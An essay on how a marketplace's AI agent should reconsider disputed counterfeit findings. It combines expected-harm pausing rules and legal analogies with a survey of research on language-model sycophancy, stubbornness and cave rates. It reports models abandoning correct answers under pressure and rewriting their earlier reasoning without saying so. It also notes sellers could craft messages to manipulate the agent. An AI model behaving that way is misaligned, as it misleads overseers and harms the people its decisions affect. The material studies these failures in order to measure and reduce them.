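|---|---|---|---|
| A debt | A written dispute | Collection stops | Verify the debt |
| A credit file | Enough information to investigate | The item stays | Verify the item |
| An unauthorised transfer | Notice with reasons | The bank keeps the money for ten business days, then credits it | Show that the customer authorised the transfer |
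| Removed copyright material | A statement under penalty of perjury | The material stays down for at least ten business days | Sue |
| A German official order | An objection, at first without reasons | The order is suspended, with exceptions | Reject the objection, or justify immediate enforcement |

These laws differ on who should have to wait while a dispute is resolved, but none lets the stronger party win by doing nothing. Michigan's unemployment system, by contrast, turned an unanswered questionnaire into a finding of fraud. To prevent abuse, copyright law sets penalties for lying, and German law makes an exception for taxes, since almost anyone could gain by objecting just to pay later.

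### A rule for pausing

The *Mathews* factors can be reduced to a comparison simple enough for an agent to make. Let *p* be the probability that the finding is right, now that the seller has disputed it. Let *C* be the harm that continuing the action during the examination would do if she is innocent. Let *D* be the harm that delaying it would do if she is guilty, including harm to buyers. Continuing does this harm only if the finding is wrong, so its expected harm is (1 − *p*) × *C*. Pausing does harm only if the finding is right, so its expected harm is *p* × *D*. The agent should therefore pause when:

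(1 − *p*) × *C* > *p* × *D*

After a flag and a dispute, the probability that the finding is right was 41 per cent. At that probability, the agent should pause if *C* is more than about 0.7 times *D*. Suppose a week-long freeze costs an honest seller $500 and releasing a counterfeiter's money costs $2,000, the same amounts as before. The expected harm is 0.59 × $500 = $295 if the agent continues the freeze and 0.41 × $2,000 = $820 if it pauses. The freeze should therefore stay, even though the seller is more likely innocent than guilty.

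But the agent can split the $6,200 by product. Nobody has complained about the cameras, and the income from them might cover her rent. If the headphones turn out to be fake, the money from them would cover the refunds. The table applies the rule to each part, and to a more drastic step the marketplace might take if it stored her stock.

| Action | Harm of continuing if she is innocent | Harm of pausing if she is guilty | Expected harm of continuing | Expected harm of pausing | Better choice |
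|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freezing all her income | $500 | $2,000 | $295 | $820 | Continue |
| Freezing the camera income | $400 | $100 | $236 | $41 | Pause |
| Freezing the headphone income | $100 | $1,900 | $59 | $779 | Continue |
| Destroying her stock of headphones | $5,000 | $100 | $2,950 | $41 | Pause |

Releasing the camera income and holding the rest reduces the total expected harm from $295 to $100. The headphones are different because nobody can restore them once they are destroyed, while locking them up for another week costs little. On these figures, the agent would have to be more than 98 per cent sure before destroying them during the dispute.

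Whether the agent should stop depends on the evidence. If the supplier confirms the invoice, the probability of guilt falls to 5 per cent, and the expected harm of freezing for another week is $475, compared with $100 for releasing everything. In a marketplace where 10 per cent of sellers deal in counterfeits, a disputed flag is right 88 per cent of the time, so a pause is justified only if wrongly continuing would do more than seven times as much harm as wrongly pausing.

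A longer examination can also change the decision. Suppose the agent cannot split the freeze and the supplier needs three weeks. If an honest seller's losses grow steadily, they reach $1,500, while the loss from a counterfeiter taking the money stays the same because it can happen only once. The expected harm of continuing the freeze is now $885, compared with $820 for pausing it, so the agent should release the money at the start. A marketplace that wants to keep a freeze in place therefore has to check disputes quickly.

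The agent has to work out which of its options it could still undo when the answer arrives. Always pausing before an irreversible action would be a simpler rule, and it works for destroying stock, but pausing a freeze means paying money out, which can be just as hard to reverse. Identifying the reversible option matters most when the agent has no reliable value for *p*, because that option lets it act on what it learns later.

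The rule also has a moral weakness, because it adds up harms to different people as though sparing one person could always make up for harming another. An operator that owes people a particular protection, by law or by its own promise, can't use the calculation to justify withholding it. The estimates of *C* and *D* also come from whoever builds the agent, so the marketplace should record them where someone else can question them.

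### Four hard cases

Suppose someone logs in to the seller's account from a new device, changes the bank details and requests a payout of $6,200. The agent blocks it. Someone then writes from the account, claiming to be the owner and asking the agent to release the money. If a thief has taken over the account, the thief wrote that message, and the block is protecting the seller. An hour's delay might cost her $20 if the request is genuine, but could save her $6,200 if it isn't. On those figures, even a 1 per cent chance of a takeover justifies the block. The agent should use the hour to reach her through contact details that were on file before the bank details changed.

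Before anyone reports the seller to the police, however, the agent should check the seller's answer. Withdrawing a report doesn't erase what the police have learned, and they may act on it whatever the marketplace later concludes. If the chance that the seller is guilty is only 41 per cent, most such reports would accuse an innocent person. A few days' delay usually does little harm if the agent preserves the listings and messages. The case for waiting is weaker if someone is in immediate danger, or if the law requires a prompt report and forbids warning the suspect, as some money-laundering laws do.

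If the report has already gone out, the marketplace can only send a correction. Similarly, under credit reporting law, when an agency deletes a disputed item, the consumer can have the agency notify anyone she names who received the item in the past six months, or in the past two years if the report was for employment purposes.

An agent handling an eviction has to be careful about which delay it counts. Suppose a court has let a tenant stay as long as she pays her rent of $1,500 a month. Her landlord's agent finds no payment for March and is about to call in the bailiffs. The tenant says she paid on the 3rd and gives a bank reference. If a wrongful eviction does $20,000 of harm and a month's delay costs $1,500, then under the rule the agent should pause unless it is more than 93 per cent sure that she hasn't paid.

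But checking a bank reference takes a day, and a day's delay costs the landlord only about $50. With that figure for *D*, the agent would have to be about 99.8 per cent sure to proceed without checking. *D* should always be the cost of the delay required for the check, not of the longest delay the operator can imagine. If a dispute does take months, the tenant could pay the disputed rent into an account that neither side controls, much as a German court can ask for security.

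The last case is a professional counterfeiter who disputes the freeze only so that he can empty the account while the dispute is being examined. If every dispute automatically releases the money, he doesn't have to convince anyone. In the invented marketplace, 54 of the 133 flagged sellers who dispute are guilty. Releasing the money to all 133 would spare the 79 honest sellers $39,500 of harm but allow the counterfeiters to do $108,000 of harm.

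An automatic release would also change who disputes. The 41 per cent figure assumes that only 60 per cent of flagged counterfeiters object. If all 90 objected to get their money out, and honest sellers behaved as before, the probability of guilt after a dispute would rise to 53 per cent. An agent setting a rule therefore has to allow for how people will change their behaviour in response.

### Pausing without rewarding everyone who disputes

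Justice Black raised this objection in another setting, and the *Mathews* majority shared part of it. It is a strong argument against releasing everything on request, but a much weaker one against a pause that covers only part of the action, ends on a known date and happens once for each ground of dispute.

A partial hold reduces what a guilty person can gain by disputing. If the marketplace keeps enough for refunds and releases the camera income, a counterfeiter who disputes gets only money that the marketplace had little reason to hold, and an honest seller gets the part she most needs. The split has to follow the evidence, so the agent would have to reconsider it if buyers also started to complain about the cameras.

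Both the seller and the marketplace should face time limits. The agent can end a pause if the seller ignores a specific question and the agent has good reason to think she received it. The freeze should lapse if the marketplace doesn't finish its own work within, say, ten business days, the period after which a bank must normally credit its customer. Otherwise the marketplace could stall by leaving her reply in a queue. A guilty seller could try to run out the deadline by naming a supplier who never answers, so in that case the agent should ask for other proof and apply the rule again with the new expected delay.

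Pausing only once for each ground of dispute prevents someone from delaying the action another week by repeating the same denial. Regulators already treat repeated disputes this way. Benton notes that a bank that has investigated properly usually has no further duty when the customer reasserts the same error. *What is a frivolous or irrelevant dispute?* (2021) describes a credit reporting dispute as "frivolous" if it is substantially the same as one the lender has already dealt with.

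If the seller first says that the agent misread her invoice and later learns that the brand has checked her serial numbers, she has a new ground for dispute and may deserve a second pause. A dishonest seller could exploit this by raising a new claim every week. The agent can reduce that risk by asking for all of the seller's grounds at the start and by pausing only as long as it takes to check each new claim.

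Penalties for false statements are another deterrent, but they can frighten honest people too. A seller who isn't sure of her wholesaler may hesitate to swear that her headphones are genuine. The marketplace would do better to punish forged documents than unsuccessful disputes.

### Whether the agent may pause on its own authority

The marketplace's agent can freeze payouts without asking anyone. If it needs approval to release them, a mistaken freeze will stay in place while the agent waits. German law avoids this imbalance. When an objection does not automatically suspend an order, the authority that issued the order can usually suspend it without waiting for the body that will decide the objection.

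The case for requiring approval is that a counterfeiter might write a message that persuades the agent to release their funds, and the marketplace or its buyers would bear the loss. A human official can also be deceived, but a counterfeiter who finds wording that works on one agent can send it from twenty accounts in an afternoon.

The agent's freedom to pause should depend on what pausing involves. Postponing its own next step, such as sending a report or destroying stock, usually only requires waiting. A short wait rarely defeats the operator's purpose, so the agent should be free to wait and tell the operator, unless the operator has ordered it to act at once. If pausing means releasing money, it commits the operator to a payment, so the agent should ask first unless the operator has given it the power to do this alone.

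The marketplace can decide most of this in advance. It might let the agent release up to $2,000 of income unrelated to a finding, and let it delay any outside report for three working days while it checks a claim that can be verified. Larger sums would need a person's approval, and someone would need to be on duty at weekends if the agent can freeze accounts then.

If the agent isn't authorized to release money and nobody answers its request, it should not work around the restriction. Microsoft's draft code for its models would also forbid doing so. The agent should tell the seller that it has recommended a release, that it can't make the payment itself, and when she can expect a decision. If the operator tells it to send the police report at once, it should at least state in the report that she disputes the accusation and list which of her claims nobody has checked.

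The agent already has permission to write in her file, so it can correct the record without waiting for anyone. It should change "Counterfeit seller" to "suspected counterfeits, disputed by the seller, invoice check pending". The change does the marketplace almost no harm if she is guilty, and if she is innocent, it may stop another program from freezing her account again next week because of the old label.

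## What language models do when their conclusions are challenged

Even if the marketplace has well-designed rules for disputes, a language model still has to read the seller's reply and decide whether to change the finding. Two rates measure how well it does this. The cave rate is the share of correct conclusions that the model abandons after a challenge, and the correction rate is the share of wrong conclusions that it replaces with the right one. An operator needs both rates, because a model can correct every mistake by always giving way and can avoid caving by never changing its conclusions.

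Researchers first noticed that models give in when challenged. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found sycophancy in five AI assistants across four kinds of writing task. They attributed it partly to training on human ratings, because people tended to prefer answers that matched their own views. In *Are You Sure?*, Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues (2023) reported the FlipFlop experiment, in which a simulated user challenged models' answers without giving any argument about the question. The user asked "Are you sure?", sometimes adding that a teacher disagreed or that the user had a PhD in linguistics. Models often changed their answers, and their accuracy fell.

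In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of open models from five families to find when in training models start to drop answers when a user objects. Versions that had not yet had the later training that turns a model into an assistant rarely did this, but every version that had been through it did so to some extent. The marketplace's agent would almost certainly use a model that has had this training.

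### In conversation and side by side

The same objection persuades a model more often when it comes from a user in conversation than when the model is shown both answers side by side. In *Challenging the Evaluator*, Kim and Khashabi (2025) gave eight models multiple-choice questions and kept the ones where a model's answer differed from another model's. The model's first answer was right about half the time, and the rival answer was right the rest of the time. They then showed the model the rival answer either as a user's reply or side by side with its own, with a request to choose the more accurate one.

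When the rival answer came with full reasoning, the models adopted it on average 56 per cent of the time if it was presented in conversation and 44 per cent if the two answers were shown side by side. Only GPT-4o-mini adopted it more often in the side-by-side format.

| How the model met the rival answer | Cave rate | Correction rate |
|---|---|---|
| Side by side with its own | 31% | 56% |
| Formal reply with full reasoning | 45% | 66% |
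| Formal reply with half the reasoning | 34% | 52% |
| Formal reply with the answer alone | 16% | 32% |
| "Are you sure? I think the answer is C." | 43% | 65% |
| Casual remark about where the two arguments diverge | 38% | 59% |
| "The answer should be C." | 76% | 93% |

Formal replies persuaded the models more often when they included more reasoning, even if that reasoning was wrong. But a casual assertion with no reasoning persuaded them more often than a full argument. DeepSeek-V3 accepted the rival answer 8 per cent of the time when a formal reply gave the answer without reasoning, and 83 per cent of the time when the reply was "The answer should be C." The formal replies also told the model to consider its earlier analysis, so casual phrasing may not explain the whole difference.

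The models also responded to the quality of the arguments. They abandoned wrong answers more often than right ones in every format, and another model that scored a sample of the arguments rated the ones that had persuaded them higher on average.

Whether this openness helps depends on how often the challenged conclusions are right. If that share is *p*, responding to challenges raises accuracy only when:

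*p* × cave rate < (1 − *p*) × correction rate

With the side-by-side rates, that holds when fewer than about 64 per cent of the challenged conclusions are right. With the flat-assertion rates, the limit is about 55 per cent. In the invented marketplace, 41 of every 100 disputed flags are right, and an agent would raise that to 61 with the side-by-side rates or 65 with the flat-assertion rates. If 10 per cent of sellers dealt in counterfeits, 88 of every 100 disputed flags would be right, and the agent would lower that to 67 or 33, respectively. Quiz rates won't carry over exactly to a marketplace, but the calculation shows that the same agent can be too firm for one marketplace and too soft for another.

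Caving can also be hard to spot afterwards. Kim and Khashabi noticed that the models seldom apologised when they gave way and instead distorted or dropped their original reasoning to fit the new answer. A marketplace employee who read only the final explanation might see a sensible argument for releasing the money and not realise that the agent had argued the opposite an hour earlier.

### A bias towards its own first answer

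Researchers can measure a model's confidence in an answer and then ask the question again with no trace of that answer, which they can't do with a person. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) used this to separate stubbornness from oversensitivity in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*. They mainly tested Gemma 3 12B, a Google model, by asking which of two latitudes was correct for a city, and calculated its confidence from the probabilities it gave each option. Then they gave it advice, supposedly from another model with a stated accuracy, and asked for a final answer. They let the model see its first answer in some trials and replaced that answer with "xx" in others.

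Gemma changed its answer in 32.5 per cent of cases when its first answer was hidden, but in only 13.1 per cent when it was visible. When the advice opposed the first answer, Gemma changed its answer in 85 per cent of cases if the first answer was hidden and 39 per cent if it was visible. When Gemma saw its first answer and received no advice, it never changed that answer, and its confidence rose even though it had no new information.

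The bias disappeared when the researchers attributed the first answer to a different model. But it was about as strong as before in a version with invented cities, where the prompt contained all the facts needed to answer. That version is closer to the marketplace agent's work, since the agent reasons from documents in a file rather than from memory.

Gemma also overreacted to disagreement. With its first answer hidden, its confidence fell on average 2.58 times as far as Bayes' rule required. Advice that agreed with Gemma moved its confidence only about 1.1 times as far as it should have. Suppose a model is 80 per cent sure of its answer, and an adviser who is right 70 per cent of the time disagrees. The likelihood ratio is 0.3/0.7, so Bayes' rule lowers the model's confidence to 63 per cent, and it should keep its answer. A fall 2.58 times as large would take its confidence to about 37 per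 cent, and it would switch.

If an adviser is right half the time on questions with two options, its advice is no evidence, just as a denial is no evidence if guilty and innocent sellers make it equally often. Yet when such an adviser disagreed with Gemma and Gemma's first answer was hidden, Gemma switched more than half the time unless it had been at least 77 per cent confident in that answer.

When Gemma saw both its first answer and opposing advice, its tendency to favour that answer and its tendency to give the advice too much weight largely cancelled out, leaving it slightly overconfident on average. But the two errors may not cancel in a particular seller's case. An agent that can see its earlier note, "counterfeit seller", may be too sure of it until she objects, and then give her objection too much weight. GPT-4o and o1-preview also favoured their first answers when they could see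 them.

A model may even favour a conclusion it never reached. In *Beyond Sycophancy*, Wang and Koch (2026) gave eight models moral dilemmas and presented positions they had not preferred as their own previous answers. GPT-4o adopted such a position 91 per cent of the time when told it was its own, 44 per cent when told it was the user's, and 17 per cent when told it was another AI's. Newer models were much less susceptible, and GPT-5.4 adopted only 12 per cent of the positions presented as its own. After adopting a position, seven of the eight models kept it in 26 to 47 per cent of cases when given an argument for the view they had originally preferred, and the eighth kept it in 86 per cent.

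These dilemmas have no agreed answer, so the experiment measures influence rather than error. It still suggests that if an older version of the agent wrote "counterfeit seller" in the marketplace's records, a newer version may read the note as its own judgement and defend it without having seen the evidence.

### Steady when re-asked, unsteady when challenged

*Stability vs. Manipulability* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) shows why running the same case several times and checking that the result stays the same isn't enough to test an agent. The researchers studied language models that judge other models' work, a common way to compare AI systems. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini each chose the better response in 100 pairs. Of the 200 decisions, 2 changed when the researchers repeated the request, and none changed when they neutrally asked the judges to reconsider.

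They then challenged each decision by arguing for the response that the judge had rejected. Sometimes they merely expressed doubt, sometimes they said that outside experts disagreed, and sometimes they gave reasons. Overall, the judge reversed 49 per cent of its decisions. The appeal to experts worked best, reversing 74 per cent, though it added no new information about the responses.

Human preferences were available for most of the pairs. The judges agreed with these preferences 67 per cent of the time at first, but only 48 per cent after the appeal to experts. Across all the challenges, the judges reversed 45 per cent of the decisions that matched human preferences and 54 per cent of those that didn't. Because about two-thirds of the decisions had matched initially, 64 per cent of the reversals moved away from the human preference.

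Dutta and Moharir also ran a check in which the challenge named a response regardless of the judge's first decision, so it supported that decision about half the time. Only 19.4 per cent of decisions flipped, and agreement with humans fell by at most about three points. The challenge changed some decisions, but it did not make the judges choose the named response more often than neutral re-asking did.

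The first experiment is closer to the seller's case because she always opposes the finding, but its 49 per cent may overestimate the reversal rate. The reported figures imply that in the second experiment, challenges that opposed the judge's decision reversed it only about 18 per cent of the time. This difference suggests that the rate depends heavily on how the researchers set up the challenge.

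The judges' stated confidence didn't help predict which decisions would flip, because it was always between 70 and 100 per cent. Other measures of confidence give conflicting results. Kumaran and colleagues found that Gemma changed its answer less often when its probabilities indicated higher confidence. Yao and colleagues found that most assistant models gave up high-confidence answers as often as low-confidence ones when an objection named an alternative. A marketplace therefore shouldn't assume that its agent will stand by a finding just because the agent reports 95 per cent confidence.

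Initial disagreement between the two judges was a better predictor of whether a decision would flip under challenge. When they had chosen different responses, 75 per cent of decisions flipped, compared with 43 per cent when they had agreed. This was a small group of 17 pairs, but it suggests that close cases are the most likely to flip.

### Arguments, denials and named answers

A rebuttal gives a model an argument and also shows it that somebody disagrees. *Who Flips?* (Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues, 2026) tried to test the effect of the argument alone. Models wrote arguments for wrong answers to exam questions. In a new session, a model that had answered a question correctly then saw one of the arguments for a wrong answer, introduced only as reasoning that supported another choice.

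The seven models abandoned between 17.5 and 97.3 per cent of their correct answers, with GPT-5.1 abandoning 23.4 per cent. Models can therefore cave without an insistent user, although these ran with their extended reasoning switched off, which may have made them easier to mislead. When the models were told that they had written the argument themselves in an earlier session, their cave rate rose by an average of 7.1 percentage points. A model's bias towards its own work can therefore lead it to abandon an answer as well as keep one.

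The average cave rate also varied by subject, from 21 per cent in elementary mathematics to 75 per cent in professional law and 81 per cent in moral disputes. A model can recalculate a sum, but it is harder to rule out a plausible argument about how a rule applies. Disputes over excuses and marketplace rules are probably closer to the legal questions than to arithmetic.

Nikeghbal and colleagues measured only caving, so a model that ignored every argument would have scored perfectly. Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, measured correction as well, and separated the act of saying an answer is wrong from the act of supplying another. In the main test, Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, answered 200 trivia questions and got 119 right. The user then sent one of several follow-up messages:

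| Follow-up message | Right answers lost, of 119 | Wrong answers repaired, of 81 |
|---|---|---|
| A request to answer again | 5 | 0 |
| "I think that's wrong", with no alternative | 71 | 12 |
| A challenge that named the right answer | 15 | 65 |
| A plausible wrong answer, stated plainly | 77 | 1 |

The empty challenge did far more harm than good because it made the model's answers less stable without indicating where an error might be. When the user named the right answer, the model corrected most of its mistakes, and most of the 15 apparent losses came from how the scoring program matched answers. But naming a wrong answer was just as effective at making the model wrong, so the model was mostly following the user's answer rather than checking it.

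When models were still wrong after one request to answer again, further requests and a fresh chat corrected almost none of the errors. Tran then gave four models a sentence retrieved from documents about the question. The models corrected 67 to 76 per cent of these persistent errors when the sentence contained the right answer, but only 2 to 12 per cent when it was the best-ranked sentence without the answer.

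Sentences without the answer also made the models abandon between 22 and 70 per cent of the correct answers that had stayed the same when the question was repeated. In the seller's case, the agent might similarly change its finding because it received a real invoice for the wrong goods, even though the invoice would prove nothing about the headphones.

The distinction between simply rejecting an answer and naming another is less clear in the seller's case than in a trivia quiz. If a user tells a model that it has the wrong capital for a country, many other cities are still possible. But the seller's claim that her headphones are not counterfeit implies the only alternative, that they are genuine. Her denial may therefore influence the model as a named answer would, even though it contains nothing to check.

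### Separating stubbornness from sycophancy

A model may keep its answer because it is stubborn or because it is right, and may change it out of sycophancy or because it has learned something. Dunlap, Parent and Widenhorn (2026) separate these cases in *Feedback Indices to Evaluate LLM Responses to Rebuttals* by running each disagreement in both directions. They add to the model's chat history an answer it never gave, follow it with a user's rebuttal in favour of another answer, and ask the model to choose between them. Then they swap the two answers and ask again.

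Suppose a model is tested twice on a pair of answers, A and B. In one test, A is in its history and the user argues for B. In the other, the answers are swapped. A model that chooses the same answer both times is consistent, one that keeps whichever answer is in its history is stubborn, and one that takes whichever answer the user proposes is sycophantic. The stubbornness score for each pair is the lower of the model's two probabilities of keeping the answer in its history, and the sycophancy score is the lower of its two probabilities of following the user. Averaging each score over all pairs gives an index from 0 to 1.

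The sycophancy score for a pair of answers is the lower of the model's two probabilities of switching, one for each direction, so that a sound preference for one answer doesn't count as sycophancy. On a question about a basketball rolling down a ramp, GPT-4.1 always switched from the crudest answer to the most expert one when the user proposed it. It switched the other way 30 per cent of the time, so its score for that pair was 0.3.

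Dunlap and colleagues tested 17 versions and settings of OpenAI models on the ramp question and on a question about a diagram of a ball on a string. No model was stubborn on the ramp question. On the diagram question, several small models scored 1 for sycophancy because they followed the user every time. GPT-5 at its lowest reasoning setting scored 0 for sycophancy and 0.76 for stubbornness. It had answered the diagram question correctly only 37.5 per cent of the time and accepted a correct rebuttal only 15 per cent of the time.

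At its highest reasoning setting, GPT-5 scored close to 0 on both indices for the diagram. At its lowest setting, it scored 0 on both for the ramp question. A model's behavior can change with the question and with how much reasoning it does, so an operator can't permanently label it stubborn or sycophantic. The scores come from only two physics problems and ten trials of each pairing, so they demonstrate the method better than they rank the models.

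The marketplace could use the method on its own files by giving the agent the same evidence twice. The first time, the evidence would come with a note that the agent had found the seller guilty and a message disputing that. The second time, it would come with a note that the agent had cleared her and a message of complaint from a buyer. An agent that sided with the note both times would be stubborn, and one that sided with the message both times would be sycophantic.

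### The missing third party

The challenges in these experiments usually came from a simulated user, and sometimes from another model or an unattributed argument. None came from someone the model had accused or denied something, and no one stood to lose a month's income. The results are therefore indirect evidence about how an agent would treat the seller, and they could mislead in either direction.

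If models give way mainly because their training rewards pleasing the user, an agent may give way less often to a seller who is not its user. Its instructions to catch counterfeiters could also make it treat her denial as something to overcome. But if she writes in the help chat, her message arrives in the same form as a user's, and the agent may defer to her as it would to any customer. The same words might affect the agent differently in an email that it opens with a tool.

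The tasks also differ from the agent's. Most of the test questions had known answers, which made caving easy to count, but the agent has to judge uncertain evidence and sometimes disputed rules. Most tests also ended after one challenge and gave the model no way to investigate. If an agent can ask the supplier to confirm an invoice, and does so, it doesn't have to simply decide whom to believe.

The results are also hard to compare because researchers measure sycophancy in different ways. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) identifies five main ones, and finds that current research doesn't examine how people perceive sycophancy. Many of the models in these experiments are small or old, and developers have since released stronger ones. The more recent models often resisted better, so an operator should measure how often its own agent gives in rather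 than rely on the rate for an older model.

A marketplace could test the missing case by replaying past disputes to its agent, using findings that the marketplace later confirmed or overturned. It would need enough wrong findings to measure how often the agent corrects its mistakes, as well as how often it abandons correct findings. It could also send each seller's message once through the help chat and once by email. If the agent changed its finding when a seller sent an invoice through the chat but not when she sent the same invoice by email, it would be responding to her role in the conversation rather than to her evidence.

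## How to reconsider without caving

Suppose the agent withdraws its finding because the seller sounds upset, and a laboratory later shows that her headphones are genuine. The agent reached the right answer for a bad reason. Now suppose her supplier confirms the invoice, the agent releases the money, and the police later discover that the supplier's clerk was selling false confirmations. The agent was wrong, but a careful investigator with the same evidence would have done the same.

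Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, judge a revision by the support the model had for it at the time, not by whether the new answer proves correct. A model can be misled by credible evidence, or reach a true answer by accepting an unsupported assertion. *Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence* (2026) applies this standard in a test. The answer the model is expected to give stays the same when a user merely insists on another one, but changes when the prompt includes a passage that supports a different answer, even though the researchers deliberately chose a passage that contradicts the facts.

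This is the right standard for a single decision. To find out whether a method of reconsidering works, the marketplace still has to count how often the method gets the right result over many cases.

### Resisting pressure and ignoring evidence

Shapira and colleagues gave four recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, multiple-choice questions that the models could answer correctly. The researchers then added a statement supporting a plausible wrong answer and varied who made it. The models followed the user more often than a neutral third party, but they followed an apparently reliable source, such as an expert or a reference work, far more often than either. Telling a model that only a private grader would see its answer, rather than the user, made little difference. An agent may therefore give way to the seller even when it has no reason to please her.

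Models were especially likely to follow a wrong answer when a lookup tool returned it. But most followed it nearly as often when the user merely said the tool had returned it. An agent with this habit would treat a seller's message that "my supplier has confirmed the invoice" almost like a confirmation from the supplier.

For another comparison, the researchers added questions that the models had got wrong, each with a statement naming the right answer, so that half of all the suggestions were correct. Sonnet 5 adopted the suggested answer 78 per cent of the time when it came from the user and 98 per cent when it came from a source described as trustworthy. For Opus 5, the figures were 21 and 27 per cent. Opus 5 looks much better if judged only by its resistance to users, but it also rejected nearly three-quarters of the suggestions from trustworthy sources, when only half of all the suggestions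 were wrong.

Instructions against sycophancy lowered both rates, and the two drops were closely correlated. In two small open models, Shapira and colleagues also found 1,000 weights, out of billions, that supported deference to users. When they set those weights to zero, the models gave in to users less often but also accepted fewer good corrections from reliable sources.

Training can have the same side effect. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) trained small models to keep correct answers under pressure. On fact-checking questions, the training reduced how often Llama-3.1-8B caved by 32.9 percentage points. But it also reduced how often the model corrected a mistake when given good evidence, by 53.7 points when the evidence came as a reference note and 48.9 points when it came as the user's own claim.

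This trade-off is common but not inevitable. On questions about obscure subjects, the same training made the model cave less and respond to evidence slightly more. When Ma and colleagues trained it for both goals at once, it kept most of the improvement on the fact-checking questions without becoming less responsive to evidence.

They also found that, before any training, all four of their models corrected fewer mistakes when the user presented the evidence as a personal claim, with an average drop of between 7 and 15 points. An agent could therefore give too much weight to the seller's insistence and too little to her evidence.

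*Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (Beigi, Shen and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models trained to resist mistaken users also reject valid corrections. A user tentatively suggested the right answer to 1,000 questions that a model had answered wrongly. Three older models, fine-tuned to disagree with mistaken users, accepted only 27.4 to 46.7 per cent of these corrections. A different training method, which rewarded each step of reasoning for bringing the model closer to the right answer, raised acceptance to between 64.8 and 79.6 per cent. Models trained this way were also about as accurate when users challenged their answers as when they didn't.

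Better training may therefore solve much of the problem, but a marketplace that rents its model from a developer usually can't retrain it this way. The marketplace has much more control over how the agent handles a dispute.

### When a second look helps

Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, asked four small open models multiple-choice questions and challenged every answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Each model could write a reply before giving its final answer. Lee varied the reply's maximum length in tokens, which are pieces of text often a little shorter than a word.

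Let *a* be the share of first answers that are right, *c* the correction rate and *k* the cave rate. The challenge repairs a share (1 − *a*)*c* of all answers and spoils a share *ak*, so accuracy changes by:

(1 − *a*)*c* − *ak*

As with Kim and Khashabi's rates, a second look helps when it repairs more answers than it spoils. Solving for *a* gives the break-even accuracy:

*a* < *c*/(*c* + *k*)

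Qwen3-4B, one of Lee's models, got 66.0 per cent of its first answers right. With the longer reply, it corrected 43.2 per cent of its mistakes and abandoned 13.6 per cent of its correct answers. The formula gives 0.34 × 0.432 − 0.66 × 0.136 = 0.057, which matches the measured gain of 5.7 points.

| Qwen3-4B on general-knowledge questions | Reply of up to 96 tokens | Reply of up to 1,024 tokens |
|---|---|---|
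| First answers right | 65.8% | 66.0% |
| Correction rate | 12.3% | 43.2% |
| Cave rate | 8.4% | 13.6% |
| Change in accuracy | −1.3 points | +5.7 points |
| Break-even accuracy | 59% | 76% |

When the model could write a longer reply, it caved somewhat more often, but the share of its mistakes that it corrected was three and a half times as large. On a set of science questions, the longer reply raised its correction rate from 21.3 to 49.6 per cent without changing its cave rate of 3.6 per cent.

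Caving was most common when replies ran out of space. Even with the longer limit, Qwen3-4B caved on 38.7 per cent of its correct answers when the limit cut off its reply, compared with 12.4 per cent when it finished. Hard questions may cause both long replies and caving, so the cut-off may not explain the whole difference.

### From quiz questions to disputed flags

In the invented marketplace, 41 per cent of disputed flags are right, which is below Qwen3-4B's break-even point of 76 per cent. Reconsidering them at that model's rates would raise the share to 61 per cent. But the break-even rule only compares reconsidering with leaving every flag alone. Because there are only two possible answers, the agent could get 59 per cent right by reversing every disputed flag without reading anything.

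The table adds another option, in which the agent withdraws a finding only if the supplier confirms the seller's invoice. As before, 70 per cent of the honest sellers who dispute and 5 per cent of the counterfeiters can get that confirmation. The last column is for the marketplace where 10 per cent of sellers sell counterfeits.

| What the agent does | Correction rate | Cave rate | Right afterwards, starting from 41% | Right afterwards, starting from 88% |
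|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps every finding | 0% | 0% | 41% | 88% |
| Reverses every finding | 100% | 100% | 59% | 12% |
| Thinks again at Qwen3-4B's rates | 43.2% | 13.6% | 61% | 81% |
| Follows the supplier's answer | 70% | 5% | 80% | 92% |

The supplier's answer is much more useful than further thought because it adds new information. Its break-even point is 93 per cent, so it helps in both marketplaces, while further thought makes results worse in the second.

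Like the earlier quiz results, Lee's rates may not carry over to real disputes, because Lee used small models, a single challenge that contained no argument, and four-option questions. *ReviewerToo* (2025) comes closer to the seller's case, because it tested AI reviewers of scientific papers, whose authors want them accepted. The reviewers performed worse after the authors' rebuttals, possibly because they deferred too much to the authors.

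The marketplace can measure its agent's rates, but it can't treat its past reversals as the correct answers. As *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (2026) points out, a reversal on appeal is a concession by the platform, not independent proof of a mistake, because the second review uses the same policy, training and tools as the first. To learn which findings were right, the marketplace would need outside evidence, such as test purchases that the brand examines.

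The two kinds of error also cost different amounts. With *H* as the harm of keeping an honest seller frozen and *G* as the harm of releasing a counterfeiter, each correction saves *H* and each cave costs *G*. A second look is then worth taking when:

*a* < *cH*/(*cH* + *kG*)

At the earlier figures of $500 and $2,000, Qwen3-4B's break-even point falls from 76 to 44 per cent. When 41 per cent of disputed flags are right, thinking again gains less than $20 per dispute, while following the supplier's answer gains about $168 before the cost of asking. Following the supplier's answer has a break-even point of 78 per cent. In the marketplace where 88 per cent of disputed flags are right, the agent should therefore require more than a confirmed invoice before it releases the money, even though following the supplier would make more of its findings correct.

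### A procedure for reconsidering

These results suggest that the agent should handle a dispute in six steps:

1. Restate the dispute as separate, neutral claims.
2. Test every checkable claim at its source.
3. Set the agent's account and the seller's side by side.
4. Have a fresh instance of the model decide without seeing the first verdict.
5. Give that instance room to finish its reasoning.
6. Record what changed and why.

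The evidence for these steps comes from separate experiments, mostly on quizzes and software, so the marketplace should test the whole procedure on old cases before relying on it.

Suppose the seller writes, "This is outrageous. You misread my invoice. I bought them from Harlow, who are authorised, and Harlow will tell you so." The agent can turn this into three questions. Does the invoice name Harlow? Is Harlow on the brand's list of authorised sellers? Did Harlow sell her these headphones?

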